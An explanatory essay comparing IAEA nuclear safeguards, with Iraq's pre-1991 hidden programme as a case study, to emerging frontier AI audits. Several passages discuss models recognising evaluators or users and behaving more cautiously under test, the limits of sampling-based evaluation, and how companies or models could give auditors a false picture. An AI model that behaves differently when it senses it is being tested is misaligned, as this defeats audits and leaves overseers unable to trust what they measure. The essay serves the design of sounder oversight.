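# How nuclear safeguards changed after missed violations, and what AI auditing can borrow

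## What nuclear safeguards and AI audits check

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses nuclear safeguards to check whether states keep nuclear material and technology out of weapons. In an AI audit, an outside party checks an AI developer's claims, systems and practices. Inspectors in both fields start from an account supplied by the inspected party and can miss whatever it leaves out. The IAEA carried out its first inspection in 1962 and later changed its methods after some very public failures, above all over Iraq's secret weapons programme before 1991. AI auditing is only a few years old, and its rules are still being developed.

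### The treaty and the inspectorate

The IAEA, based in Vienna, was founded in 1957 to spread the peaceful use of atomic energy and to ensure, as far as it can, that its help serves no military purpose. A General Conference of all member states sits above a 35-member Board of Governors. The Secretariat, led by a Director General, employs the inspectors. When they find something wrong, the Director General reports it to the Board, which decides what to do.

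Most of the inspectors' work follows from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which entered into force in 1970. Its five nuclear-weapon states are the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China, which had all exploded a nuclear device before 1967. They promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help others build them. Every other party promises never to acquire them and accepts safeguards so that outsiders can check the promise. In return, the treaty confirms the right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits its parties to share equipment and knowledge for that purpose. All parties, including the five, also agree to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

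The treaty does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept inspection. Each has instead signed a voluntary offer agreement, under which the state lists civil facilities it is willing to open and the IAEA chooses which of them to inspect. One reason for these offers, according to the agency's glossary of safeguards terms, IAEA (2022), was the worry that inspection would put other states' nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage.

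For everyone else, the working document is the comprehensive safeguards agreement, modelled on the IAEA text INFCIRC/153. The state accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in all peaceful nuclear activities on its territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere. It must keep national accounts of that material and send the IAEA a first report on all of it within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. After that, it reports changes as they occur. It also describes the design of its nuclear facilities and lets inspectors in to check its accounts against the material. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states, of which 182 had comprehensive agreements.

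The agreement is based on tracking nuclear material because nobody can build a nuclear weapon without it, and because it is hard to make and fairly easy to measure. Its stated objective is the timely detection of the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material, and deterrence through the risk of early detection. Inspectors had to define each of these terms in a way they could use for planning.

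Diversion means removing material from peaceful activities for weapons "or for purposes unknown", so inspectors do not have to find a bomb to establish it. A significant quantity is the approximate amount of material from which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of the fissile isotope uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, which is uranium containing at least 20 per cent of that isotope. Whether detection is timely depends on how fast a state could turn the material into bomb parts. The IAEA estimates seven to ten days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium still inside used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low enriched uranium, so material closer to a weapon needs more frequent checks. In a July 2025 letter, the IAEA reminded Iran that the agency aimed to detect the diversion of one significant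 quantity of highly enriched uranium within one month (IAEA, 2025).

These definitions gave inspectors goals that they could measure and budget for. They also focused attention on individual facilities, because the quantity and timeliness goals applied to each one separately. The agreements covered all of a state's peaceful nuclear material, but the IAEA acknowledges that until the 1990s safeguards focused primarily on material at declared sites, those the state had reported. Inspectors could meet every goal at every declared site without knowing whether the state had declared all its sites.

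### Correctness and completeness

Suppose a wholesaler gives an inspector a list of the firm's stock. The inspector counts the crates in the warehouse, opens a few, and finds everything on the list. The list is correct, but it is incomplete, because the wholesaler also rents a warehouse across town that isn't on it. Counting more carefully in the first warehouse would not reveal the second, and it might even do harm if a run of perfect results persuades the inspector that the firm has nothing to hide.

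In every state with a comprehensive agreement, IAEA inspectors now look for declared material missing from declared facilities, undeclared production or processing at those facilities, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state. "Undeclared" covers anything that a state had a duty to report and did not, even if the omission was accidental.

Completeness is much harder to establish, because it requires evidence that something does not exist. The IAEA concedes that absolute assurance is impossible and aims for "credible assurances" instead. Its results show how much the two tests differ in difficulty. Many states have added an Additional Protocol to their comprehensive agreement. The protocol, based on a 1997 model, gives the IAEA more information and wider access. The agency will consider its "broader conclusion", that all nuclear material in a state remains in peaceful activities,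 only if both agreements are in force. According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), which responds to the IAEA's report for 2025, the agency had drawn that conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating another 63 with both agreements in force.

### What an AI audit examines

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal by several dozen researchers from evaluation groups, universities and policy institutes, limits the category to companies whose models are no more than a year behind the state of the art. A company can therefore leave the category if it stops improving its models.

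A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts step by step. Developers save copies along the way, called checkpoints, and usually release the final one. Earlier checkpoints may behave quite differently, for instance because they predate the training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests. Developers also use models themselves, often before the public can and sometimes without ever releasing them. This internal deployment matters to an auditor because a model can do harm inside a company, or from inside it, that no test of the public product would reveal.

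A model evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves. One evaluation might test whether a model can break into a protected computer network, and another whether it deceives its user when a lie would help it finish a task. An AI audit may include such tests, but it also examines whether the company's claims are true, how well the company guards its model weights against theft, and who has the power to stop a release. Brundage and colleagues distinguish verification, which confirms a specific claim such as the amount of computing power used in training, from evaluation, which measures the properties of models and of the organisations that run them. An audit, as they define it, does both, with deep access to non-public information.

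By that standard, they judged that frontier AI auditing did not yet exist at the end of 2025. Most outside evaluators had only an ordinary user's access and examined a model once, although companies kept changing it afterwards. The closest thing to a real audit they could point to was a review by the evaluator METR of a report in which the developer Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by its own models. They placed the review at the lowest of four levels of assurance. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and nobody yet knows how to do such an audit.

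AI audits face the same warehouse problem. When a developer publishes safety results for a new model, it makes a declaration. An auditor can rerun every test and confirm every number without learning that staff have spent the past two months working with a stronger checkpoint that the results do not mention.

### Who the assessors are

Three kinds of outside assessor were at work in December 2026. METR and Transluce are nonprofits that specialise in testing advanced models. Governments have their own institutes, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose pre-release tests have found safety problems that developers then fixed. The commercial firms include UL Solutions, a long-established product-testing company, and the AI Underwriting Company, which has proposed a standard that insurers could use to price AI risks. Staff from both firms co-wrote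 *Frontier AI Auditing*. Some assessors are now embedded within developers, with access to non-public systems and staff.

None of these groups has the same standing as an IAEA inspector, who works under an agreement that the state cannot change alone. Brundage and colleagues point out that outside evaluators depend on the developer's goodwill for access and sometimes for money. Paying auditors commercial fees does not solve this problem, and they cite Enron and Wirecard as warnings of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Government institutes avoid that pressure but struggle to hire and keep enough specialists.

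Demand for auditors is about to rise. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 30 September 2026) reported a voluntary agreement between the US president and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies have since agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). But Krywko noted in September, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that no standard exists for a rigorous audit.

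Among nuclear agreements, this arrangement is probably closest to the voluntary offer agreements of the five nuclear-weapon states, rather than the comprehensive agreements that bind other states. The inspected party decides what to offer for inspection, and the inspectors choose from that.

### What counts as a missed violation

A missed violation is conduct that an inspection is meant to detect but doesn't. The definition is fairly clear in the nuclear field, where a state breaks its safeguards agreement if it diverts nuclear material or builds an enrichment plant without reporting it. If inspectors visited throughout and noticed nothing, they missed a legal violation.

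AI developers have fewer obligations to break. Some laws apply, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the European Union's AI Act with its code of practice. Brundage and colleagues found that the two state laws only partly cover deliberate misuse and unintended model behaviour, and leave out harms such as emotional dependence on AI. The European code goes further. Much of what else binds developers is company policy and voluntary promises. So a miss in AI often means dangerous conduct that the check should have revealed, whether or not it broke a law. For example, an evaluator has missed something if it clears a model that then attacks other people's computers in ordinary use.

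The looser meaning makes it harder to hold anybody responsible for a miss. Someone first has to settle whether the check should have covered the conduct, and both the developer and the auditor have reason to say it was out of scope. The obvious remedy is to write down, before the work starts, what the audit is meant to reveal. Brundage and colleagues offer a reasonable starting list: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, failures of information security, and harms from people's interactions with AI, such as addiction. None of the four comes with a threshold as definite as 8 kilograms of plutonium, so an audit that doesn't set its own will leave room for argument afterwards.

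### The company and the model

Nuclear inspectors have to account for evasion by people, whether in a government or at a single plant. The material itself can't evade them, because plutonium weighs the same whether or not it is being inspected. An AI auditor inspects both a company and its model, and either can give a false picture without the other's help.

The company writes the declaration and largely decides what the auditor sees. It may conceal things or make honest mistakes. The model's behaviour under test can also change with the circumstances. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, may change how it behaves. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce found a related effect when they gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The differences were small on average, Krywko reports, but the models tended to answer more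 cautiously and reason at greater length when the user appeared to work for an AI company. In their reasoning traces, the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer, older models sometimes mentioned that they had recognised the person, but this sign is no longer visible in newer models. The experiment examined whether models recognise users, not whether they recognise tests, but an auditor is also a user and may well be recognisable.

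A candid company can therefore give a false assurance because its model behaved unusually carefully in the company's own tests. Conversely, a model may behave identically in every test while the company runs a different checkpoint internally, or while managers overrule staff who wanted to delay a release. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction errors" for wrong conclusions that come from treating one component as if it represented the whole organisation. An auditor needs records and conversations with staff to learn about the company, as well as tests of the model that it cannot easily tell from ordinary work.

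## Checking what has been declared

The most routine part of an inspector's job is to confirm that a declaration is correct. The IAEA does this through material accountancy, in which inspectors compare a state's records of its nuclear material with measurements of the material itself. The agency has added many other methods since the 1990s, but it promised that accountancy and its verification in the field would remain at the core of safeguards (IAEA 2014). An AI auditor can borrow the statistical methods almost unchanged. The physical checks are harder to borrow, because accountancy relies on nuclear material being in only one place at a time.

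### How material accountancy works

To account for nuclear material, the plant operator first divides the plant into material balance areas, where staff can measure everything that enters or leaves and take stock of what is inside. A storage vault might form one area and a processing line another. Staff record each transfer in a ledger, which shows how much material should be in each area at any moment. The state's nuclear authority reports every change to the IAEA and sends an itemised list whenever the operator takes stock.

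Operators must take a full physical inventory at least once a year, and inspectors come to check it. They compare the plant's ledger with the state's reports, trace entries back to shipping papers and laboratory records, and independently calculate how much material should be present. Then they count items, weigh containers and measure radiation through the container walls. For more precise results, they take small samples, which chemists at the agency's laboratory in Seibersdorf, Austria, usually destroy in the analysis. Inspectors also test the operator's instruments by having the operator measure standards of known content. At headquarters, staff match each reported shipment against the receipt reported by the other party.

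The IAEA glossary gives the equation that closes the account:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

MUF stands for material unaccounted for. PB is the stock at the beginning of the period, X is everything added, Y is everything removed, and PE is the stock at the end. If a plant starts with 100 kilograms, receives 500 and ships 480, its books show 120. If the measured stock is 119, one kilogram is unaccounted for.

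The significance of that kilogram depends on the plant. At a reactor, inspectors can count the fuel assemblies, so MUF should be zero, and any other figure calls for an investigation. At a plant that processes powders, liquids or gases, MUF is almost never zero, because some material stays in the equipment and no instrument is exact. Inspectors there have to decide whether the figure is larger than measurement error can explain.

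Between visits, the agency relies on seals and cameras. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container since the inspectors left. Some seals are wire loops with unique markings, while others contain electronics that log each opening. If the seal is intact, inspectors can rely on the last measurement instead of repeating it. If it is broken, they measure the material again to find out whether any is missing, since seals also break by accident or in emergencies.

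### How much and how soon

The significant quantities and conversion times below come from the 2022 edition of the IAEA glossary. The timeliness goals, which determine how often inspectors need to check, come from the 2001 edition. These goals apply in a state unless the IAEA has concluded that the state has no undeclared material or activities, in which case the goals may be longer.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to convert into bomb parts | Timeliness goal |
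|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, uranium-233 or highly enriched uranium, not irradiated | 8 kg plutonium, 8 kg uranium-233, or 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | As above | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low enriched, natural or depleted uranium | 75 kg uranium-235 (or 10 tonnes natural or 20 tonnes depleted uranium) | 3–12 months | One year |
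| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 3–12 months | One year |

These numbers reflect policy as well as physics, as IAEA (1983) acknowledged in a booklet on the aims and limits of safeguards. Critics have argued that they are too lax. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, repeated an earlier proposal by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, to cut the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight. The group estimated that a bomb needs between 1 and 6 kilograms of plutonium, depending on the builder's skill and the size of the explosion.

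Cochran also found the timeliness goals puzzling. If a state can turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in ten days, inspectors could meet a one-month goal and still arrive about three weeks too late. The ten-day figure is realistic, since Cochran estimates that Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. Even prompt detection would leave diplomats too little time to act.

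The 1983 booklet explains much of the gap. A proper inventory at a processing plant means stopping production and cleaning out the equipment, which often takes longer than ten days, so an inventory every ten days would leave no time to run the plant. Operators could manage no more than four a year, and most would resist more than one or two. So the agency set goals it could hope to meet, and used cameras and seals to cover some of the time between inventories. According to Cochran, it fell short of even those goals because it lacked resources and member states resisted more frequent inspections.

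### Sampling a declared stock

If a state removes plutonium from a declared store without changing its records, some containers will hold less than the records show. Inspectors can find the shortfall only by measuring those containers. Measuring every container in the store would take too long, so they measure a random sample.

The size of the sample follows from a short calculation. Let the store hold N items, of which the state has falsified d. If inspectors measure n items, any one falsified item escapes with probability 1 − n/N, and all of them escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^d. The inspectors decide what risk of missing everything they will accept, call it β, and solve for n:

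n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

If a state has 200 items containing one kilogram of plutonium each, it has to empty eight of them and put dummies in their place to obtain a significant quantity. With β at 0.05, the eighth root of β is 0.688 and n is 62.5, which inspectors round up to 63. Measuring 63 items, fewer than a third of the total, gives them a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one dummy.

The IAEA often accepts a lower probability of detection. It usually sets the probability at 90, 50 or 20 per cent, which in this store would mean measuring 51, 17 or 6 items. Even a small chance of detection may deter a government with a lot to lose, but an inspector who has measured six items out of 200 and found them all in order has not learned much.

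The number of items inspectors must measure depends heavily on d, and therefore on the significant quantity. If the IAEA cut the plutonium figure from eight kilograms to one, the state could divert a significant quantity by replacing a single item with a dummy, and inspectors would have to measure 190 of the 200 items. Measuring more items costs more, which is one reason arguments over a threshold are also about budgets.

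A careful state might avoid dummies and remove 40 grams from every item, which also adds up to 8 kilograms. Any item the inspectors picked would then be short, but they would need an instrument that can reliably detect a 4 per cent shortfall to notice. Inspectors therefore check many items quickly to find dummies and measure a few slowly and precisely to find small losses. They also have to prevent material from being moved while they work, since the state could fill the gaps with material borrowed from another plant.

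### When measurement error hides a loss

The state can also remove the material from both the plant and the books, and hope the loss passes for ordinary measurement error. Sampling won't detect this, because every remaining container holds what the records show. The missing amount appears only in the material unaccounted for (MUF), where inspectors have to distinguish it from measurement error.

A plant that separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year from used reactor fuel would be roughly the size of the large commercial plants that Cochran discusses. The IAEA glossary gives the expected uncertainty of a material balance at such plants as 1 per cent, compared with 0.2 per cent at a uranium enrichment plant. The standard deviation of the MUF is therefore 1 per cent of 8,000 kilograms, or 80 kilograms. Even if nobody has taken anything, the yearly figure will vary around zero by about that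 much.

If inspectors accept a false alarm in 5 per cent of years when nothing is missing, they should raise the alarm when the MUF exceeds 1.65 standard deviations, or 132 kilograms. For a real loss to trigger the alarm 95 per cent of the time, it must be 1.65 standard deviations larger than that threshold. The loss would then be 3.3 standard deviations, or 264 kilograms, which is 33 significant quantities.

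A loss of exactly one significant quantity would set off the alarm in about 6 per cent of years, hardly more often than if nothing were missing. Lowering the false alarm rate would make losses even harder to detect. At the 1 per cent false alarm rate that the 2022 glossary gives as an example, the loss would have to reach about 318 kilograms.

More frequent balances help detect a sudden theft. If the plant drew up a balance every month, and the uncertainty stayed at 1 per cent of that month's throughput, inspectors could detect a loss of about 22 kilograms within the month. Monthly balances would help much less against gradual theft, because some errors come from a scale or calibration that is always wrong in the same direction, and repeating the measurement doesn't average them out. Cochran concluded that a state with a large reprocessing plant could take a significant quantity in about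 a month without detection.

The IAEA conceded part of this in a 1983 booklet. At a few plants handling low enriched uranium, inspectors had to set their detection goal as high as five significant quantities instead of one. The agency argued that the state would still have to enrich that uranium further or irradiate it in a reactor, and that inspectors might catch it then. This argument is weaker for separated plutonium, which a state could turn into a weapon within days or weeks. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* therefore warned the agency against pursuing newer, more flexible approaches at the expense of better accountancy at declared plants.

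Neither calculation can reveal an undeclared store. The N in the sampling formula is the number of items on the state's list, and plutonium that is never recorded in the accounts changes none of the four terms in the material balance.

An operator can keep material out of the accounts even inside a declared plant. Cochran quotes Marvin Miller, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, on how an operator could feed undeclared uranium into a declared enrichment plant after the monthly inspection and remove the product before the next one. According to Miller, safeguards as of 2005 could not detect low enriched uranium made this way.

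### Sampling a model's behaviour

An evaluator who runs a model many times to see whether it misbehaves is also taking a sample. Suppose a model does something dangerous, such as deleting files it was told to leave alone, once in 1,000 runs. The chance of seeing no case in n independent runs is 0.999^n, so the evaluator needs about 3,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. As a rule of thumb, the number of runs needed for a 95 per cent chance is three divided by the rate of the behaviour.

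By the same rule, if 300 runs turn up no incidents, the evaluator can be 95 per cent confident only that the incident rate is below about one in 100. If a model carries out ten million tasks a day, a rate of one in a million still means ten incidents a day. An evaluator would need three million runs to have a good chance of seeing one in testing.

A grader, either a person or another model, also has to recognise the behaviour in the transcript. If the grader detects only 80 per cent of real cases, roughly 3,750 runs are needed instead of 3,000. False alarms are probably the bigger nuisance. A grader that wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless runs would produce about 30 false alarms in 3,000 runs, alongside three real cases, and staff would have to read them all. Nuclear inspectors fix their false-alarm rate before testing, and AI evaluators would benefit from doing the same.

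The calculation holds only if test runs resemble real use. A nuclear inspector draws a random sample from a list of actual containers, so the sample represents the stock, but nobody has a list of everything users will ask a model to do. An evaluator may learn a lot about one scenario from three thousand runs of it, but very little about the thousands of other scenarios they never thought of. Evaluation awareness makes the sample even less representative.

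Sampling works better on a company's records, which do form a finite list. Suppose a developer claims that a human reviewed each of 400 changes its models made to security software. If ten of those claims are false, an auditor who wants a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them needs to check 104 claims, chosen at random. The auditor should choose the sample, and only after the company has handed over the complete list. Otherwise the company could alter the records it knows the auditor will read.

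### What can be counted in AI

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) is the most systematic attempt to apply the nuclear inspectors' tools to AI. Krawec looked for equivalents, for both model development and the computing hardware behind it, of 24 tools that the agency uses to evaluate states. The tools fall into three groups, depending on whether the information comes from the state, the inspectors' own work or elsewhere. Krawec then judged how hard each equivalent would be to build, what institutions it would need, who would be willing to use it and how soon it could start.

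The closest equivalent to material accountancy in this scheme is a hardware inventory report. A nuclear operator's inventory list gives the type, quantity, form and location of all the material in an area. A developer or data-centre operator would similarly list its chips, servers, memory, storage, networking equipment and cooling systems. The list would go confidentially to a central authority, as states' declarations do, since few companies would publish such details. Krawec rated the idea's feasibility as low because no existing authority could demand the reports.

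Voluntary reporting did better, with a medium rating. States already send the IAEA some information that they aren't required to, such as extra trade data, and AI developers publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities, risks and test results. Krawec suggests that companies could add summaries of their computing use, known cases of misuse and the specific results of attempts to make a model misbehave. A public database of open sources, which doesn't depend on the companies' consent, got the highest rating of the three tools that Krawec discusses in detail.

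Krawec's ratings measure how easily somebody could set up a tool, not how much an auditor would learn from it. With a perfect list of chips, an auditor would know how much computing a company owns, but not whether its newest model can design a pathogen. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, applies this objection to the whole nuclear comparison. Rost argues that inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, whereas a model's capabilities have no physical equivalent. Tests can show that a capability is present but can't prove that it is absent. An evaluator may also need to be as capable as the model to find out what it can do, whereas an inspector doesn't need to be as capable as the state to weigh its plutonium.

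Part of this applies to nuclear inspection as well. With a sample of 63 items, the inspectors accepted in advance a 5 per cent risk of overlooking missing material. But they could calculate that risk because they knew how many items were on the list and how much plutonium a bomb requires. An AI evaluator usually knows neither the full range of situations a model will meet nor how much of a capability is too much. Rost's point about the inspector's own ability is strongest for skills that the model doesn't display. It is weaker where tests have checkable answers, because checking a solution is often easier than finding it.

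Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, replies that although the finished model may be intangible, training it takes large numbers of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Belfield compares a training run to uranium enrichment, which inspectors can watch while it happens. If recent growth continued, the largest run of 2030 could use tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people. The chips would also be easier to trace than nuclear equipment in one respect, because many steps in their supply chain involve only one to three companies, while each item on the main nuclear export-control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

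Belfield writes that governments could give each advanced chip an identity number and keep a register of owners, which auditors would check at random. Belfield also describes sending coded challenges to random chips in a data centre. A chip that answers too late may be busy with a training run that nobody reported, and the auditor can check for this without seeing the content of the work.

The reply assumes that capability keeps following computing power, as Belfield acknowledges. It would be much weaker if developers found much more efficient training methods or learned to spread a training run across many smaller sites. Belfield gives 10^26 computing operations as an example of a threshold for closer scrutiny. Every gain in efficiency lets a company build a stronger model below any such threshold, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes slowly if at all. A regulator would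 have to keep lowering the threshold, and each reduction would cover more ordinary computing.

Another difference would remain even with better monitoring. Material accountancy is possible because taking plutonium from a vault leaves less of it there, whereas copying a model's weights leaves the original file unchanged. The 1983 booklet noted that nuclear material is much easier to account for than explosives, poison gas or bacteria. A model is more like bacteria, since anyone with one copy can make more.

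Computing time is somewhat like plutonium, because a chip that is busy with one job can't give the same capacity to another. An auditor could therefore draw up a balance in chip-hours by subtracting declared training, declared use by customers and staff, and idle time from the total available. A company with 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours a year. If its records were as uncertain as a reprocessing plant's, at 1 per cent, a hidden job would have to occupy nearly 40,000 chips for a month before the yearly balance had a 95 per cent chance of revealing it. Digital logs could be far more exact, but the company keeps them, so the auditor would want an independent check such as the electricity meter.

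Somebody would then have to decide how many missing chip-hours matter, as the IAEA once did with kilograms of nuclear material. The number should probably be small, because adapting an existing model takes much less computing than training a new one. The auditor would also need to close the balance more than once a year, since a major training run takes only months. And the balance would not include any chips that the company rented through an undeclared subsidiary.

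## Finding out why a violation was missed: Iraq in 1991

Iraq kept most of its nuclear weapons programme out of the accounts from the start. It had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors visited twice a year to check the material it had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, the inspectors learned that Iraq had spent a decade trying to make material for a bomb, and that much of the work took place at a site they regularly visited.

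### Tuwaitha before the war

The site was the Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre, a few kilometres south of Baghdad. It had hundreds of buildings, but inspectors could enter only four locations: two research reactors, a store for fresh fuel and a small laboratory that made fuel. This account comes from Rich Hooper, who joined the inspections in July 1991, in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of interviews with former inspectors published by the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL). According to Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, the four locations took up little more than a quarter of the site.

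After Israel bombed an unfinished reactor at Tuwaitha in 1981, Iraq surrounded the site with earth walls at least 30 metres high to keep out low-flying attackers. Demetrius Perricos, who led the first post-war inspection, told PNNL that inspectors had not known what was happening behind the walls.

Inspectors came every April and November, so the Iraqis knew when they would be away. Iraq secretly irradiated uranium in the declared IRT-5000 reactor, processed it in a laboratory at Tuwaitha and recovered about five grams of plutonium, according to IAEA reports collected on the Federation of American Scientists' page *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*. Five grams is far short of a significant quantity, but Iraq had made it with a reactor that inspectors visited.

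None of this affected what the agency reported. Its annual conclusion in those years covered the nuclear material that states had placed under safeguards, according to Bytchkov and Carlson's *Conceptualisation in the IAEA safeguards system and the formation of safeguards culture*. That conclusion seems to have been right for Iraq's declared fuel. Dillon and Baute's *An Overview of the IAEA Action Team Activities in Iraq* reports that the highly enriched fuel for both reactors appeared intact when inspectors returned in May 1991. Iraqi staff had moved the irradiated fuel during the bombing and buried it in pits on farmland, but they readily showed the inspectors where it was.

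### What Iraq had built

Iraq decided in late 1981, a few months after the Israeli raid, to enrich its own uranium. Its preferred method was electromagnetic isotope separation, in which charged uranium atoms fly through a magnetic field and the lighter uranium-235 follows a tighter curve. The United States had used the method for the Hiroshima bomb and later declassified much of it. According to Albright (1997), in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*, the method attracted Iraq because published literature described it well, the main equipment was not on export-control lists, and inexperienced engineers could build large static machines more easily than fast-spinning ones.

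Iraq did most of the development work at Tuwaitha, in a new research area that inspectors had never visited. It was fitting out a production plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, and building a second at Ash Sharqat. Dillon and Baute calculate that the two plants together would have made about 20 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for one bomb. But by Albright's account, Tarmiya was at least a year behind schedule and would not have produced its first 15 kilograms before 1992. A separate group was developing gas centrifuges with German help and had got one good machine running. Others were designing the weapon.

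Estimates of the size of Iraq's programme vary. The Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Activities* (2002) counts thirty sites with nuclear activities, of which Iraq had declared only Tuwaitha. FAS (1998) puts the number at more than twenty, including sixteen main facilities. Dillon and Baute put the cost above $3 billion. Davis and Kay (1992), in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, thought it might be $5–10 billion and estimated that the programme employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers.

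Iraq also planned the kind of violation that inspectors were best prepared for. In August 1990, after invading Kuwait, its leaders ordered a crash programme to build one bomb from the safeguarded reactor fuel. According to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, Iraq intended to wait until inspectors had made their routine visit in November, then take the fuel, enrich some of it further and have the material ready for a weapon by April 1991.

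April was also when the inspectors would normally have come back. By the IAEA's own conversion times, a state that knew the timetable could in principle turn the fuel into bomb parts between two visits. Iraq probably could not have done so, because it was several months behind when Allied bombing stopped the work in January. Albright thinks it unlikely that Iraq would have had a device before the summer. Inspectors arriving in April would probably have found the fuel missing and the bomb unfinished. The bombing meant that this was never tested, and the IAEA learned of the plan only in 1995.

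### How the programme came to light

On 3 April 1991 the UN Security Council adopted resolution 687, which set the terms of the ceasefire. It required Iraq to declare everything it had that was relevant to nuclear weapons, and it gave the IAEA powers that ordinary inspectors have never had. Inspectors could go anywhere at any time, talk to anyone, see any document and use any technology. Kelley (2023), who took part in the inspections, notes in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that Iraq had no say over the inspectors' nationality, equipment or how long they stayed. Jacques Baute, who later led the IAEA's Iraq team, called these "dream conditions" and doubted that any state would ever grant them by treaty.

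In its first declaration, Iraq denied having any weapons-usable material. Its second, nine days later, covered the facilities the IAEA already knew about and a uranium plant at Al Qaim, but none of the sites built specifically for the weapons programme. When the first team of 35 arrived in mid-May, it found that the Iraqis had stripped the suspect buildings at Tuwaitha, wrecked some further after the bombing, and scattered debris from elsewhere to hide the traces.

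The team did better at Tarmiya, which Iraq described as a transformer factory. Thorne recalls that the inspectors noticed its huge electricity supply and many identical distribution cabinets, neither of which fitted that description. They took photographs, which a veteran of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, sorted into two piles in Vienna. One pile showed a building for the first stage of enrichment and the other showed a smaller building for the second, as at the American plant in Oak Ridge.

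Meanwhile reconnaissance photographs had shown Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha as soon as the first team left. The discs were magnets for separating uranium. The second team went to look for them, but guards at a military camp turned it away, and when it got in three days later the equipment was gone. Three days after that, the inspectors arrived unannounced at a different camp. Guards stopped them at the gate, but two inspectors climbed a nearby water tower and saw a convoy leaving through a rear exit. Two others chased it by car and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles, many with their loads uncovered.

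On 7 July Iraq declared its enrichment work and nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported, but it still denied that it had been developing a weapon. In September, acting on intelligence, a team of inspectors searched two buildings in Baghdad and found the programme's papers, including a progress report on weapon development. Iraqi officials kept the inspectors in a car park for days because the inspectors would not give up the papers.

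Most of these finds depended on foreign intelligence about where to look and on resolution 687, which let inspectors get there before the evidence was moved. Technical skill also mattered. At Tarmiya, for example, inspectors wiped surfaces, and laboratory analysis of the particles they collected revealed nuclear material that a transformer factory would not contain.

Even with unlimited rights, inspectors made slow progress. Hooper told PNNL that one centrifuge design baffled some of the world's best specialists, and that the Iraqis took two years to produce the man who could explain it, which he then did in five minutes. Iraq hid the true location of the centrifuge programme until August 1995, when Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons effort, left the country. Iraq then hurried to disclose what it expected him to reveal, including the crash programme.

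### Five questions about a miss

After a failure like this, an inspectorate may be tempted to improve whatever it already does well. More precise measurements would not have helped in Iraq, because the declared fuel was where it should have been. Five questions help to find the cause, and the answers call for different repairs:

1. Was the activity outside what the inspectors were checking?
2. Did the inspectors lack the right to go where it took place, or did they have the right and not use it?
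3. Did somebody hold information that never reached the inspectors, or that they did not use?
4. Did habits and incentives discourage suspicion?
5. Would a reader of the inspectors' report have learned what they did not know?

Most of Iraq's programme lay outside the inspections, which checked whether declared material had stayed in place. Iraq had never declared the uranium it meant to enrich. The plutonium experiment and the crash plan were exceptions because both involved facilities or fuel under safeguards. Inspectors could deal with those by monitoring the use of declared reactors more closely and making visits less predictable, but these measures would not have led them to the undeclared enrichment site at Tarmiya.

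Limited access rights only partly explain the miss. Routine inspections took the IAEA to the four locations that held declared material and gave it no right to enter neighboring buildings. But comprehensive agreements also let the agency request special inspections when it had too little information to judge whether a state was complying. Kelley finds that the agency has been reluctant to use them, with only two minor exceptions, in Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993, and argues that it has in practice forfeited the right. An inspectorate that blames a missed violation entirely on a lack of rights will ask for new ones, and it may leave those unused too.

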